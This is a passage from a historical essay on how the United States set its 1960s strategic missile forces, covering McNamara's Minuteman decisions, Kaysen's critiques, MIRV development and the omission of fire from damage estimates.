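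The first reason was Kaysen's objection to the argument from diminishing returns. Enthoven had justified the force by "getting to the flat of the curve", and Kaysen asked how flat it was. A somewhat smaller force would have looked much the same on the graph.

Kennedy's staff made a similar case in writing on 13 November 1961. The State Department files the paper as Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, although the writer refers to General Taylor, by then the president's military representative, in the third person. McNamara's analysis had persuaded everyone who reviewed it that the armed services were asking for too much. Most reviewers thought it also counted against McNamara's own figures, especially given the new intelligence. They asked whether deterrence required 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities, when the 29 already committed could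 threaten about 150.

According to WGBH's interviewer, Enthoven replied that the White House staff did not know about the other problems the Pentagon had to consider. When the interviewer asked Kaysen what those were, he talked about politics. A decision in Washington is "not merely the conclusion of a seminar", he said. McNamara had to consider what Kennedy and the Democrats in Congress had said during the campaign, as well as the Air Force, which still did not accept the lower estimates.

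McNamara answered that he was ordering missiles that would be in service five to seven years later, and nobody could know how many the Soviet Union would have by then. He suspected that Kaysen had planned for the most probable Soviet force. McNamara thought a defence secretary had to plan for the "most probable worst case", a force near the top of the plausible range, and he had based the figure of 1,000 on that. He conceded that Kaysen "may well have been right".

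This is a serious argument, but his 1961 memorandum weakens it. He told Kennedy that if the Soviet Union built far more missiles than expected, the United States would find out in time to respond. The Pentagon was expanding its capacity to more than 60 Minutemen a month, and a new one would then take about 26 months from order to silo. A lead time of five to seven years may be right for a weapon that engineers have yet to design, but Minuteman was already in production. At 60 a month, the factories could have made another 400 in seven months. This capacity was insurance against a Soviet surge and reduced the need to buy the missiles in advance.

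### A number Congress would accept

McNamara was under much heavier pressure to build more. For the 1963 budget the Air Force wanted to order 600 more Minutemen, and he proposed 100 in fixed silos and 50 on mobile launchers. The service plans would have produced 2,600 by 1967. The general commanding SAC wanted 10,000, a figure McNamara recalled the Air Force chief of staff cutting to 3,000. McNamara also remembered riding with Kennedy and the general at Vandenberg, a missile base in California, when the general began a sentence with "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen". Kennedy interrupted to ask McNamara whether they were ordering that many, and McNamara told him it was 1,000.

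Kaysen thought that the Air Force reached such numbers by adding a safety margin to every estimate and then multiplying the estimates together. If planners assume 50% more Soviet missiles than they expect, assign 50% more warheads to each, and buy 50% more to cover failures, each allowance looks modest, but together they multiply the required force by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4.

In *Danger and Survival*, his 1988 history of nuclear policy, Bundy judged that McNamara had picked "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary (quoted by Krepon on Arms Control Wonk). Some critics thought that fewer missiles would do, but the alternatives that mattered politically were the Air Force's proposals for 2,400 to 10,000.

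Bundy was writing more than 25 years later about an administration he had served in, and his account makes 1,000 look like a moderate compromise. Documents from the time mostly support him. The staff memorandum of November 1961 warned Kennedy that many Americans thought national security required ever more missiles, and that even McNamara's figures might strike them as small. McNamara said Congress constantly pressed him to buy more. But for a time he planned for 1,300, so he cannot have thought Congress would accept only 1,000.

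In December 1962, when his advisers were discussing the next budget, Kennedy said that the missiles were good only for deterring the Russians and that the United States already had plenty for that. "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," he added, according to the transcript in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962).

### Kaysen's note of October 1963

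On 25 October 1963 Kaysen sent Bundy a comment on McNamara's latest draft. McNamara was now proposing 1,200 Minutemen by 1969 and, for the first time, based his case on assured destruction. He compared this force with larger ones and with one of 950. Kaysen wrote that, with small changes of emphasis, the same arguments would justify 950.

The table below shows what the whole American force, including submarines and bombers, would do to the Soviet Union in a second strike in 1969. The last column has the revised figures from McNamara's November draft, which Gordon sent to Johnson in December.

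| Minutemen in the force | Deaths, expected case (August) | Deaths / industry, pessimistic case (August) | Deaths / industry, pessimistic case (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 17% / 30% | 17% / 30% |
| 950 | 68% | 25% / 45% | 29% / 50% |
| 1,000 | not given | not given | 30% / 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 30% / 51% | 32% / 53% |
| 1,400 | 73% | 33% / 55% | 33% / 54% |

In the expected case, 250 more missiles would have raised Soviet deaths from 68 to 71 per cent of the population. Kaysen said this clearly did not justify buying them, so the argument for 1,200 depended on the pessimistic case, in which deaths would have risen from 25 to 30 per cent.

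Kaysen then asked how likely the pessimistic case was. It required six things to go wrong together. The Soviet Union would have to build fallout shelters across the country and missile defences around 10 to 15 cities, which he counted as one factor. Its missile force would have to be at the top of the predicted range, more reliable than expected and more accurate than expected. American missiles would have to be less reliable than expected and less likely to survive an attack. Kaysen assumed that each factor was as likely as not, though he thought this gave the Pentagon's estimates too little credit. The chance of all six was then (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64.

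The figure of 1 in 64 is correct only if the six factors are independent, and some of them may not be. A Soviet government that decided on a large missile force might well spend heavily on defences and accuracy too. If the four Soviet factors always went together, there would be three separate chances instead of six, and the probability would be 1 in 8. Kaysen's argument still holds, because he had chosen odds of one half for each factor to favour the Pentagon. With odds of one in five, the probability falls to 1 in 125 even if the Soviet factors go together, and to about 1 in 16,000 if all six are independent.

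The extra missiles would cost about a billion dollars over five years. The case for them was somewhat better on damage limitation. If Americans had adequate fallout shelters and there was enough warning to hit the Soviet force, 250 more Minutemen would reduce American deaths from 84.5 million to 81 million. Kaysen called the difference fairly small. It is small as a share of the total, but it amounts to 3.5 million people, and McNamara might have defended the purchase more convincingly on those grounds than on assured destruction.

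The November revision bears on whether McNamara fitted the test to the force. The test he adopted that month, 30 per cent of the population and half of industry, almost exactly matched what his proposed force of 1,200 Minutemen had achieved in the pessimistic case of the August table, which was 30 and 51 per cent. By November his analysts had raised their estimates, and 1,000 missiles now reached 30 and 51 per cent. The 950 that Congress had already approved fell short by one percentage point of deaths. The match does not prove that he derived the standard from the force, but the standard did not lead him to the force, since he was already asking for 1,200 missiles in August.

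Kaysen also compared the reasons McNamara had given in three successive years with the forces he had proposed:

| | 1961 plan, for 1967 | 1962 plan, for 1968 | 1963 plan, for 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main justification | Controlled counterforce | Limiting damage if deterrence failed | Assured destruction |
| American ballistic missiles | 1,987 | 2,163 | 1,972 |
| High-urgency Soviet targets | 1,225 | 848 | 750 |
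| Fixed Soviet missile sites | 925 | 612 | 550 |

(McNamara's own table for 1961 adds up to 1,887 American missiles, so Kaysen's first figure may be a slip.)

The force hardly changed, although the justification for it changed every year. Kaysen noted that the small shift in the force was, if anything, in the wrong direction. In 1961, when McNamara was arguing for counterforce, he planned to have about two missiles for every fixed Soviet missile site. By 1963 he had played counterforce down, but he planned to have more than three and a half per site.

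In his covering note Kaysen suggested that the numbers might be the lowest that McNamara thought the armed services would accept. He did not press the point because the savings in the coming budget would be only $50 million and he did not want to give Senator Goldwater, then preparing to run for president, an issue to attack. He expected Enthoven to "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures", and for that year he was right. Gordon pointed out in December that on expected factors the force met the new standard without any Minutemen, but he asked only for a slower schedule and was willing to keep the goal of 1,200. One objection he expected was that Congress and the public would find it hard to accept a budget that did not add to the strategic forces.

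The number eventually came down to 1,000, the smallest force in the November table that met the standard under pessimistic assumptions. It was also the round figure McNamara had first proposed in 1961, and either fact could explain why he stopped there. Assured destruction gave him a reason to refuse more missiles, though it did not determine how many to buy.

### When the forecasts were too low

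In the mid-1960s the forecasters instead underestimated the Soviet force. In 1965 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 514 and 582 ICBM launchers in fiscal year 1968. In his 1966 memorandum to Johnson, McNamara raised that estimate to between 600 and 700, because the Soviet Union was now deploying the SS-11, a small new missile, about 20 per cent faster than its previous peak rate. He forecast between 660 and 1,000 for 1971. For a separate calculation about 1976 he assumed 1,000 ICBMs and 211 submarine missiles.

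By 1 October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 submarine launchers, according to an intelligence paper on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. Perhaps 120 of the ICBMs were meant for targets in Europe. Even without them, the Soviet Union had 40 per cent more ICBMs than McNamara had assumed it would have in 1976, and more than twice as many submarine missiles.

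Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in 1958 that a small arsenal might not survive an attack, argued in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet forces had often been too low. He wanted to disprove the common belief that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the arms race. The figures support him for the late 1960s but not for the early 1960s. The Air Force's pessimistic forecast for mid-1964 was about 850 Soviet ICBMs, but the Soviet Union had no more than 364 even in 1966. By then American analysts could count Soviet launchers fairly accurately, but they underestimated how many more the leaders in Moscow would order. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes the low forecasts to a failure to see how much those leaders would sacrifice "to match or exceed" American missile deployments.

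McNamara justified buying extra missiles by saying that the Soviet force might be larger than expected. In the end it was, but extra Minutemen were poor insurance against that danger. His 1966 memorandum compared the ten-year cost of having a thousand pounds of weapons ready to fire after a Soviet attack. With Minuteman it was $6.9 million after a light attack and $62 million after a heavy one, which would destroy most of the silos. With Polaris it was $31.8 million in both cases, because the submarines would survive. Minuteman was much cheaper if the Soviet force stayed small but twice as expensive if it became large, so anyone who seriously feared a large Soviet force had reason to buy submarines instead.

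Planning for a bad case is reasonable when a shortage would be much worse than a surplus and would take years to fix. It gives a government good reason to protect its weapons, keep several kinds and maintain spare production capacity. It does not determine how many to buy, because a planner can always imagine a worse case. McNamara planned for the "most probable worst case" and arrived at 1,000 missiles, while SAC's commander, facing the same uncertainty, asked for 10,000.

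Planners can also add a safety margin for the same fear more than once. McNamara admitted to WGBH that he was certain "far less" damage than the level he had set would have been unacceptable to Soviet leaders. He had exaggerated the level to be safe, and the country had bought a much larger force than deterrence needed. The 1963 calculation then tested whether the force could reach that level if American missiles performed badly and Soviet forces and defences were at their strongest.

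Although the Minuteman force was meant as insurance against a Soviet build-up, it may also have encouraged one if Soviet leaders were trying to match American deployments, as the CIA's history suggests. McNamara acknowledged in his September 1961 memorandum that American decisions would influence how many ICBMs the Soviet Union built, but his tables assumed the same range of Soviet forces whether the United States had 1,000 Minutemen or 2,600. Kennedy's staff raised the possibility of a Soviet response that November and found it difficult to analyse.

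## How did a fixed requirement produce thousands more warheads?

The United States stopped adding long-range missile launchers in 1967, when it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles. In a November 1965 memorandum, the Department of Defense had planned to keep the total at 1,710 until 1974. But the Pentagon then replaced many of the missiles with new ones that carried several warheads each, so the same launchers could eventually strike more than four times as many targets. McNamara defended the change as a way to keep meeting the old requirement of 400 delivered one-megaton warheads.

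The force needed to inflict a fixed level of damage can grow. The Soviet Union could not change the requirement of 400, but it could lower two of the four rates that determined how many missiles the United States needed to meet it. More accurate Soviet missiles would destroy more American silos and reduce the survival rate, and an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which shoots down incoming warheads, would reduce the penetration rate. In the earlier illustration, the United States needed about 770 missiles, but it would need about 3,090 to do the same damage if Soviet improvements halved both rates.

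### The greater-than-expected threat

Planners normally based these rates on the intelligence agencies' forecasts. In November 1965 McNamara told Johnson that he had also studied Soviet forces stronger than those forecasts, which planners called greater-than-expected threats. He expected three or four years' warning of a new Soviet weapon, and perhaps less for missiles with several warheads.

The idea for this threat came from American laboratories. The United States was developing missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target, and an interceptor that worked above the atmosphere. McNamara asked what would happen if the Soviet Union had both. He had no evidence that the Soviets were working on such warheads, so his analysts assumed their programme had started on the same date as the American one.

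They imagined these warheads on the SS-9, a large missile the Soviet Union was about to deploy. By mid-1972, 200 SS-9s with up to 15 warheads each could attack every Minuteman silo three times. If accurate enough, the warheads would destroy the land-based missiles, but the submarines could still retaliate. The United States could also counter an ABM system without the new SS-9s. Its missiles could release chaff, which hides warheads from radar, for less than a tenth of what the defence would cost the Soviet Union. The danger came from the combination, because the SS-9s would destroy the Minutemen and the interceptors might then stop the smaller attack from the submarines. McNamara called this "an extremely high and very unlikely threat", but he recommended having a new submarine missile, Poseidon, ready by 1970 in case it appeared.

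In his 1966 memorandum, McNamara again planned for this combination as the "worst case", with different numbers:

| | 1965 memorandum | 1966 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| SS-9s with separately aimed warheads, 1972 | 200 | 100 |
| Warheads on each | up to 15 | 6, of three megatons each |
| Total warheads on these SS-9s | up to 3,000 | 600 |
| Working long-range interceptors, 1972 | 2,400 | 2,475 |
| Working short-range interceptors, 1972 | none | 1,800 |
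| Minutemen with several warheads | 300 | 400 |
| Poseidon | develop now, decide on production later | deploy on 31 submarines |

The assumed attack had shrunk by four-fifths, although it would grow to 900 warheads the following year. The assumed defence and the American programme had both grown by about three-quarters.

The Soviet forces that intelligence could see were much smaller. The agencies had found no sign of separately aimed warheads, and they expected the defences around Moscow to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. They disagreed about a second system, called Tallinn, which some analysts thought was meant to shoot down bombers. McNamara nevertheless wrote in a memorandum on missile defence late in 1966 that the United States had to plan for Soviet defences around major cities by the early 1970s. Tallinn proved weak and no major threat to assured destruction, according to the State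 Department's summary of the documents. The Soviet Union did not deploy an ICBM with separately aimed warheads until 1975.

In 1966 McNamara declined to commit to ten additional submarines, missile-carrying ships or a new ICBM, and he dismissed more extreme threats as too unlikely to act on.

### The price of the same 400 warheads

In 1965 McNamara's analysts estimated what it would cost to guarantee the delivery of 400 one-megaton equivalents against two possible Soviet forces. The costs cover fiscal years 1966 to 1975:

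| | Smaller Soviet force | Larger Soviet force |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in 1975 | 740 | 1,550 |
| Submarine missiles in 1975 | 225 | 300 |
| Bombers and tankers in 1975 | 420 | 500 |
| Extensive ABM defence of 25 cities | not assumed | assumed |
| American cost of assured destruction | $16.8 billion | $28.5 billion |

The United States would pay 70 per cent more for the same amount of destruction. The analysts had designed the larger force as a Soviet response to an American missile defence, so the extra $11.7 billion was partly a cost of defending American cities.

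That cost weakened the case for damage limitation. Against the smaller Soviet force, the most extensive set of defences and additional missiles would cost $35.7 billion and cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 130–135 million to 50–80 million. If the Soviet Union responded with the larger force, a similar programme would leave 75–100 million Americans dead, and the United States would also have to spend more to protect its ability to retaliate.

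McNamara's main argument against using Nike-X, the American ABM system, to protect cities from a Soviet attack was that it would leave the United States "no better off than we were before". He believed that the Soviet Union had "essentially the same requirement" for assured destruction. If both governments insisted on being able to destroy a certain share of the other country, each would answer the other's defences with more offensive weapons. He was already responding to Soviet defences in this way, and listed Poseidon and the new Minutemen among the steps that would offset them.

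He also wrote in 1966 that a Soviet planner making very cautious assumptions might expect the imagined SS-9 force, with the Soviet Union's submarines and older missiles, to kill fewer than 10 per cent of Americans after an American first strike. McNamara hoped that protecting this force would leave the Soviet government less money for ABM systems and additional warheads. But a Soviet planner who used McNamara's standard of 20 to 25 per cent would have asked for more missiles.

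### How one missile hits several targets

MIRV stands for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. A re-entry vehicle is the heat-resistant shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. After the missile's main rockets burn out, a small final stage called the bus continues with its own guidance system and engines. It releases one warhead, which has no engine, on a path to the first target, then slightly changes its own speed and direction before releasing the next. Since the bus can make only small changes, the targets must lie within a limited area. The earlier Polaris A-3 missile had no such bus, and its three warheads all fell around a single target.

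The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarises a weapons laboratory's declassified history, which traces the bus to rocket stages that could put several satellites into different orbits. The laboratories also had to design small hydrogen bombs, and in 1966 the Pentagon decided to enlarge Minuteman's third stage so that it could lift the load. The resulting Minuteman III carried three warheads of about 170 kilotons each, whereas the first Minutemen had one of 1.2 megatons. Poseidon carried up to 14 warheads of 40 kilotons each, according to *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016).

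Equivalent megatons show what the Pentagon gained and lost by dividing the payload. The table compares 100 missiles of each type and assumes ten warheads on each Poseidon. The last two columns assume that every Soviet interceptor destroys one warhead.

| 100 missiles | Warheads | Total megatons | Equivalent megatons, no defence | Equivalent megatons, 100 interceptors | Equivalent megatons, 300 interceptors |
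|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Minutemen | 100 | 120 | 113 | 0 | 0 |
| Minuteman III | 300 | 51 | 92 | 61 | 0 |
| Poseidon | 1,000 | 40 | 117 | 105 | 82 |

Minuteman III has less than half the explosive power of the older missile but can destroy about four-fifths as much area, and the defender must stop three warheads instead of one. Poseidon forces the defender to stop ten. McNamara estimated that a Soviet interceptor would cost about $6 million even if each launcher had two reloads, so ten interceptors would cost about $60 million. A Poseidon missile would cost about $2 million once the Navy had paid for its development.

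Against an undefended country, however, dividing Minuteman's payload made it slightly worse at destroying cities. Converting 550 of the 1,000 missiles to Minuteman III more than doubled the number of warheads but reduced the force from about 1,130 equivalent megatons to about 1,015. The real loss was probably smaller, because small warheads waste less of their effect on small towns. Still, Minuteman III helped with assured destruction only if the Soviet Union built the defences that McNamara imagined.

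### 1,710 launchers, 7,000 targets

The first Minuteman III entered service in 1970 and the first Poseidon in 1971. In the end the Air Force converted 550 Minutemen, more than McNamara had proposed, and the Navy converted the 31 submarines he had recommended. With ten warheads on each Poseidon, the launchers could strike this many separate targets:

| | Launchers | Targets before MIRV | Targets after conversion |
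|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| Titan II, an older and larger ICBM | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 656 | 5,120 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

(Each Polaris missile counts as one target, even if it carried three warheads. Bombers are not included.)

The submarine figure is consistent with the "over 5,000" warheads in Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the decision. Putting three warheads on each Minuteman III also made the silos more tempting targets, since one Soviet warhead that hit a silo would destroy three American ones. In 2010 the Pentagon announced that it would reduce all its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each, saying this would lower the incentive to strike first, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010).

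### Who wanted MIRV, and why

McNamara publicly justified the new warheads mainly by pointing to Soviet defences, but the idea had a different origin. In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than Minuteman missiles. They thought of dividing the payload to cover all the targets, and only later realised that this would also help against an ABM system. In 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, testified that Congress had been paying for the work before the United States discovered the Moscow defences. The 1965 memorandum supports their testimony. It recommended Minuteman III partly because each missile could destroy three separate targets that lacked strong protection, a reason that did not depend on Soviet defences.

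Albert Wohlstetter made a technical version of this argument to the Senate in 1969, quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?*. He said a missile needs several warheads to overwhelm a defence, but does not need to aim them separately. Separate aiming is useful for hitting targets that are far apart. This is mostly right, but a bus can also spread the warheads out on their way to the target. The American interceptor was meant to destroy unprotected warheads up to 100 miles away, so a similar Soviet weapon could have destroyed a tight cluster with a single shot.

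The evidence that planners wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos is more mixed. The laboratory history lists a better first-strike capability among the expected benefits, and in November 1964 the Pentagon told the Navy to design the future Poseidon for protected military targets as well as cities. But in 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared ten 50-kiloton warheads with one ten-megaton warhead. The small warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected targets, but only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many protected silos. The Navy then chose even smaller warheads for Poseidon, and Congress blocked money for greater accuracy in 1969 and 1970.

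Leitenberg argues that the Navy could hardly have wanted more than 5,000 warheads for cities alone. That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the warheads were so small. All 496 Poseidons carried about 580 equivalent megatons, and McNamara expected only 56 per cent of the submarines to be on station. That leaves about 325 equivalent megatons, less than the 400 he wanted to deliver. Leitenberg's stronger evidence is that the Pentagon had assigned 400 Poseidon warheads to NATO's war plans by 1980, and that 40 kilotons could easily destroy many military targets, such as airfields.

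Civilian officials at first had to press the Navy and the Air Force to accept MIRV. Ted Greenwood describes the services' reluctance in *Making the MIRV* (1975), a detailed history that Brendan Green and Austin Long use in the collection by Krepon and colleagues. He found that most naval officers saw Polaris as secondary to their real work of fighting at sea, and some in the Air Force feared that better missiles would take money from aircraft. SAC also doubted that several small warheads were as good as one large one. To win over the Air Force, the civilian officials agreed to pay for a separate multi-megaton warhead. Nitze, then secretary of the Navy, had to intervene to get Poseidon approved.

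The Air Force also resisted MIRV because its generals wanted more Minutemen, and MIRV let McNamara say that they could cover more targets without adding missiles. Green and Long report that the Air Force turned to MIRV only when its case for more missiles looked hopeless. In the November 1965 memorandum, McNamara approved the new warheads and noted that the Air Force now accepted a force of 1,000. The re-entry vehicles for 300 Minuteman IIIs would cost $220 million over five years and add 600 warheads. At the 1961 price, 600 more Minutemen would have cost over $3 billion. The $220 million excludes the new rockets, but the Air Force was already replacing its oldest missiles.

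The most convincing explanation for why civilians pushed so hard for MIRV is that it was a cheap way to meet demands for target coverage without raising the ceiling on launchers. The greater-than-expected threat also let McNamara present it as part of assured destruction. Herbert York, a former Pentagon research chief, thought the technology had so much momentum that the United States would have deployed MIRV by the early 1970s whatever officials decided. Leitenberg disagrees, because officials had asked for these weapons and could have refused to deploy them once they were developed. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union released a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite but did not develop the technique into MIRV.

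### After the ABM Treaty

In 1969 Foster told Congress that MIRV was a hedge against Soviet defences, and that the United States could negotiate over it if the Soviet Union was not trying to protect its cities. The ABM Treaty of 1972 met that condition by keeping both countries' defences very small. But by then MIRVs were already in silos and at sea.

The treaty did not remove the other reasons for adding warheads. The Soviet Union had more launchers, and a separate agreement signed with the treaty froze that lead, so American officials saw additional warheads as compensation. The United States had also tested MIRVs before the Soviet Union. Gerard Smith, by then the chief American arms negotiator, recalled that his side had proposed a ban on deployment that would let it keep producing the weapons it had tested. The Soviet side had proposed a ban on production and deployment that would let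 it catch up in testing. The United States could not have verified that ban.

Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also feared a revolt in Congress and the Pentagon if they gave up MIRV. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) gives reasons to doubt that this fear was decisive, since both men were willing to offend the same people by opening relations with China and abandoning a nationwide missile defence.

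On 4 March 1974 Senator Stuart Symington asked James Schlesinger, by then defense secretary, why the United States needed MIRV if the Soviet Union had no ABM system. "We do not," Schlesinger replied. He said the purpose of developing it was to be prepared if Moscow broke the ABM Treaty. The treaty had made a large Soviet defense much less likely, but a planner could still imagine one. The same day, Schlesinger told the committee that submarine missiles were no longer mainly for use against cities, and that they would suit his new plans for selective strikes.

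## What did the destruction figures leave out?

In October 1971 the public opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described what he called the McNamara fallacy in a talk to a club of sales executives in New York. People who commit it measure whatever is easy to measure, ignore everything else or give it an arbitrary number, assume that what is hard to measure matters little, and finally behave as if it did not exist. O'Mahony (2017), writing about hospital statistics, summarizes the fallacy as "if it cannot be measured, it is not important". The usual example is the Vietnam War, in which McNamara's department judged progress by counting enemy dead. The count was unreliable, and even an accurate one could not have shown how long North Vietnam was willing to fight.

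The charge fits assured destruction only in part. McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union. But he then chose an arbitrary number, which is Yankelovich's second step, and his analysts worked with that number from then on.

### Fire

Fire was the largest physical effect missing from the figures. If a one-megaton bomb burst high over a city, its light would burn the paint off a wooden house four miles away within about a second, and the blast wave would flatten the house about 15 seconds later. Fires would start over a huge area at once and merge, and the rising hot air would pull in hurricane-force winds. Heat and poisonous gases would kill nearly everyone in the burning area. In *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, the physicist Postol (1986) estimated that such bombs would kill two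 to four times as many people as the government's standard method predicted. That method applied the death rate at each level of blast pressure in Hiroshima to bigger bombs. Postol warned that the radius of the burning area was very uncertain, partly because fog or cloud would block much of the light.

Some officials noticed the omission early. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited the staff writing the first SIOP in November 1960 and told the president that they "used blast effects as the only criterion of damage", according to documents collected in Burr (2004), *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*. The defense secretary, Thomas Gates, shared his concern, and Admiral Burke told the Navy's senior officers that firestorms were certain. The target staff answered in a June 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur", and continued to plan for blast alone.

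The historian Lynn Eden argues in *City on Fire* (2004) that by ignoring fire, planners could demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. By what she calls a very conservative estimate, fire would double the damage. She attributes the omission to organisational habit. Air Force analysts had learned to measure blast during the Second World War, and they built a system that rated each type of building by the pressure needed to wreck it. They refined the system at nuclear tests, where staff kept the test houses from burning so that they could measure the blast properly.

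Zimmerman (2005), reviewing Eden's book *Whole World on Fire*, accused her of inventing a conspiracy. He also objected that blast had destroyed far more of Hiroshima than fire had, and that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that she had argued against the idea of a conspiracy, and that Zimmerman had got the size of her example bomb and the height of its explosion wrong. A letter in Physics Today added that blast also starts fires by wrecking anything flammable, and that the Americans who surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki complained that fire damage made the blast damage hard to assess.

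Zimmerman's point about calculation is a fair defence of the planners of 1961 but a poor one of their successors. During the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode developed a method for predicting mass fires, which he thought could be as reliable as the predictions for blast. In the early 1990s the admiral second in command of the target staff cancelled the research, saying that "fire is gravy". Leaving fire damage out because it was hard to predict meant counting it as zero, which nobody in the argument believed it was.

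Equivalent megatons, the unit that the analysts used, also leave out fire, because they measure only blast, which fills a volume. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so the distance at which it can start fires grows with the square root of the yield, and the area grows in direct proportion to the yield, apart from what the air absorbs. An eight-megaton warhead's blast therefore wrecks four times the area that a one-megaton warhead's does, but its heat can ignite up to eight times the area. The difference matters for MIRVed missiles such as Poseidon. A hundred Poseidons and a hundred older Minutemen have nearly equal equivalent megatons, at 117 and 113, but the Poseidons carry a third of the total yield and could set fire directly to only about a third of the area.

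### One attack, three death tolls

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, showed how much depends on the choice of model. McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001), in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, simulated two attacks on Russian cities. In one, a single Trident submarine fired all its 192 warheads, of 475 kilotons each, at the European part of the country. In the other, 150 Minutemen with one 300-kiloton warhead each attacked cities all over Russia. The researchers chose aim points to kill as many people as they could, and then worked out the deaths in three ways:

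| Model | Deaths, 192 submarine warheads | Share of Russians | Deaths, 150 Minuteman warheads | Share of Russians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is in a reinforced concrete building, and deaths depend on damage to the building | 17.6 million | 12% | 9.4 million | 6% |
| Death rates at each blast pressure follow Hiroshima | 34.9 million | 23% | 31.5 million | 21% |
| Everyone inside the area of a mass fire dies | 54.3 million | 36% | 56.2 million | 37% |

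McNamara's best-known test was killing a quarter of the population. The submarine falls far short of that in the first model, just misses it in the second and easily passes it in the third. The estimates differ by a factor of three for the submarine and six for the Minutemen. By comparison, doubling the attack from 200 to 400 warheads in McNamara's 1968 table raised deaths by about 40 per cent. An analyst's assumptions about how people die could therefore affect the estimated death toll more than the number of weapons did.

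The first model is deliberately cautious, but the Pentagon used a similar method. In the 1970s its planners had a shortcut for estimating how many people a given number of warheads would kill in a city. It assumed that the whole population was in multistorey concrete buildings at night without warning, and it counted only deaths from blast and the radiation released at the moment of the explosion. The third model probably overestimates deaths, since it assumes that everybody within nine kilometres of each explosion dies, and Postol himself called the outer limit of the fire zone highly speculative. The death toll in a real attack would depend on the weather.

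McNamara's figures also left out the slower effects of fallout, such as contaminated food. Critics sometimes say that the figures ignored fallout altogether, but his analysts' estimates of deaths fell when they assumed that the Soviet Union had fallout shelters, so the estimates must have included it. The amount of fallout depends on the height of the explosions. When McKinzie and colleagues assumed that the warheads exploded at ground level, deaths and injuries together approached 60 million, and the fallout was so lethal that it hid most of the differences between the three models.

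Counting fire would have lowered the number of warheads that McNamara needed. In 1964 he estimated that 100 delivered warheads would kill about 25 million Soviet citizens. If fire doubled that, the toll would be 50 million, or 21 per cent of the population, which meets the lower end of the standard he later used. He could then have justified 100 warheads instead of 400. Fire also weakens his argument for a margin in case Soviet leaders built shelters, because a basement protects people from fallout but not from the heat and carbon monoxide of a mass fire above it. Eden's criticism would make the limit much lower without changing the method of setting it.

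The omission mattered more in estimates of American deaths. A planner who wants to be sure of deterring an enemy can reasonably leave out doubtful effects, because the actual destruction would only be greater than estimated. But a planner estimating how many Americans a missile defence would save has reason to include them, because leaving them out undercounts the deaths. Burr (2023) describes a 1969 study for the arms control talks that estimated scores of millions of deaths on each side from blast alone, and its authors admitted the totals were too low. McNamara already thought damage limitation was a bad bargain, and a full count would have strengthened his case.

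Nobody in the 1960s counted the effect on the climate of smoke from burning cities, which scientists began to study seriously only in the 1980s. Burr cites a recent projection that a large nuclear war would kill five billion people, mostly through famine and many in countries that had no part in the war. The attacker's own people would go hungry even if nobody fired back. McNamara's curve therefore left out a reason for a government to limit its arsenal for its own safety, whatever its enemy owns.

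### What Soviet leaders feared

The curve shows how damage grows with the number of warheads, but deterrence depends on what the other government believes will happen and how much it cares. The Pentagon's usual briefing for Johnson dealt with this in a sentence. His chief of staff recalled in a memoir, quoted by the National Security Archive (2018), that officers told the president the American counterstrike would throw the Soviet Union back into the Stone Age, and that since its leaders were "sane" they would never attack.

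Sane leaders may not have wanted to attack at all. The National Security Archive, relying on later interviews with Soviet officials, reports that a first strike was never part of Soviet doctrine. Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and Alexei Kosygin, the deputy premier, rejected proposals from some in the military for a pre-emptive strike capability. If Soviet leaders had no wish to attack, the absence of a Soviet attack is no evidence that 400 warheads were needed or that 100 would have been too few.

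The best evidence about what deters a government comes from American officials, because historians can read what they wrote. In 1962 McNamara told Kennedy why he would not buy the first-strike force the Air Force wanted. About 100 Soviet missiles would survive such a strike and could kill roughly 50 million Americans, which McNamara wrote was not an "acceptable" level of damage. Fifty million was about a quarter of the American population, close to the share of the Soviet population he later wanted American forces to be able to kill. So in one documented case, the prospect of losing a quarter of the population was enough to rule out an attack. A tenth might also have been enough, and McNamara himself later said that far less than his standard would have deterred.

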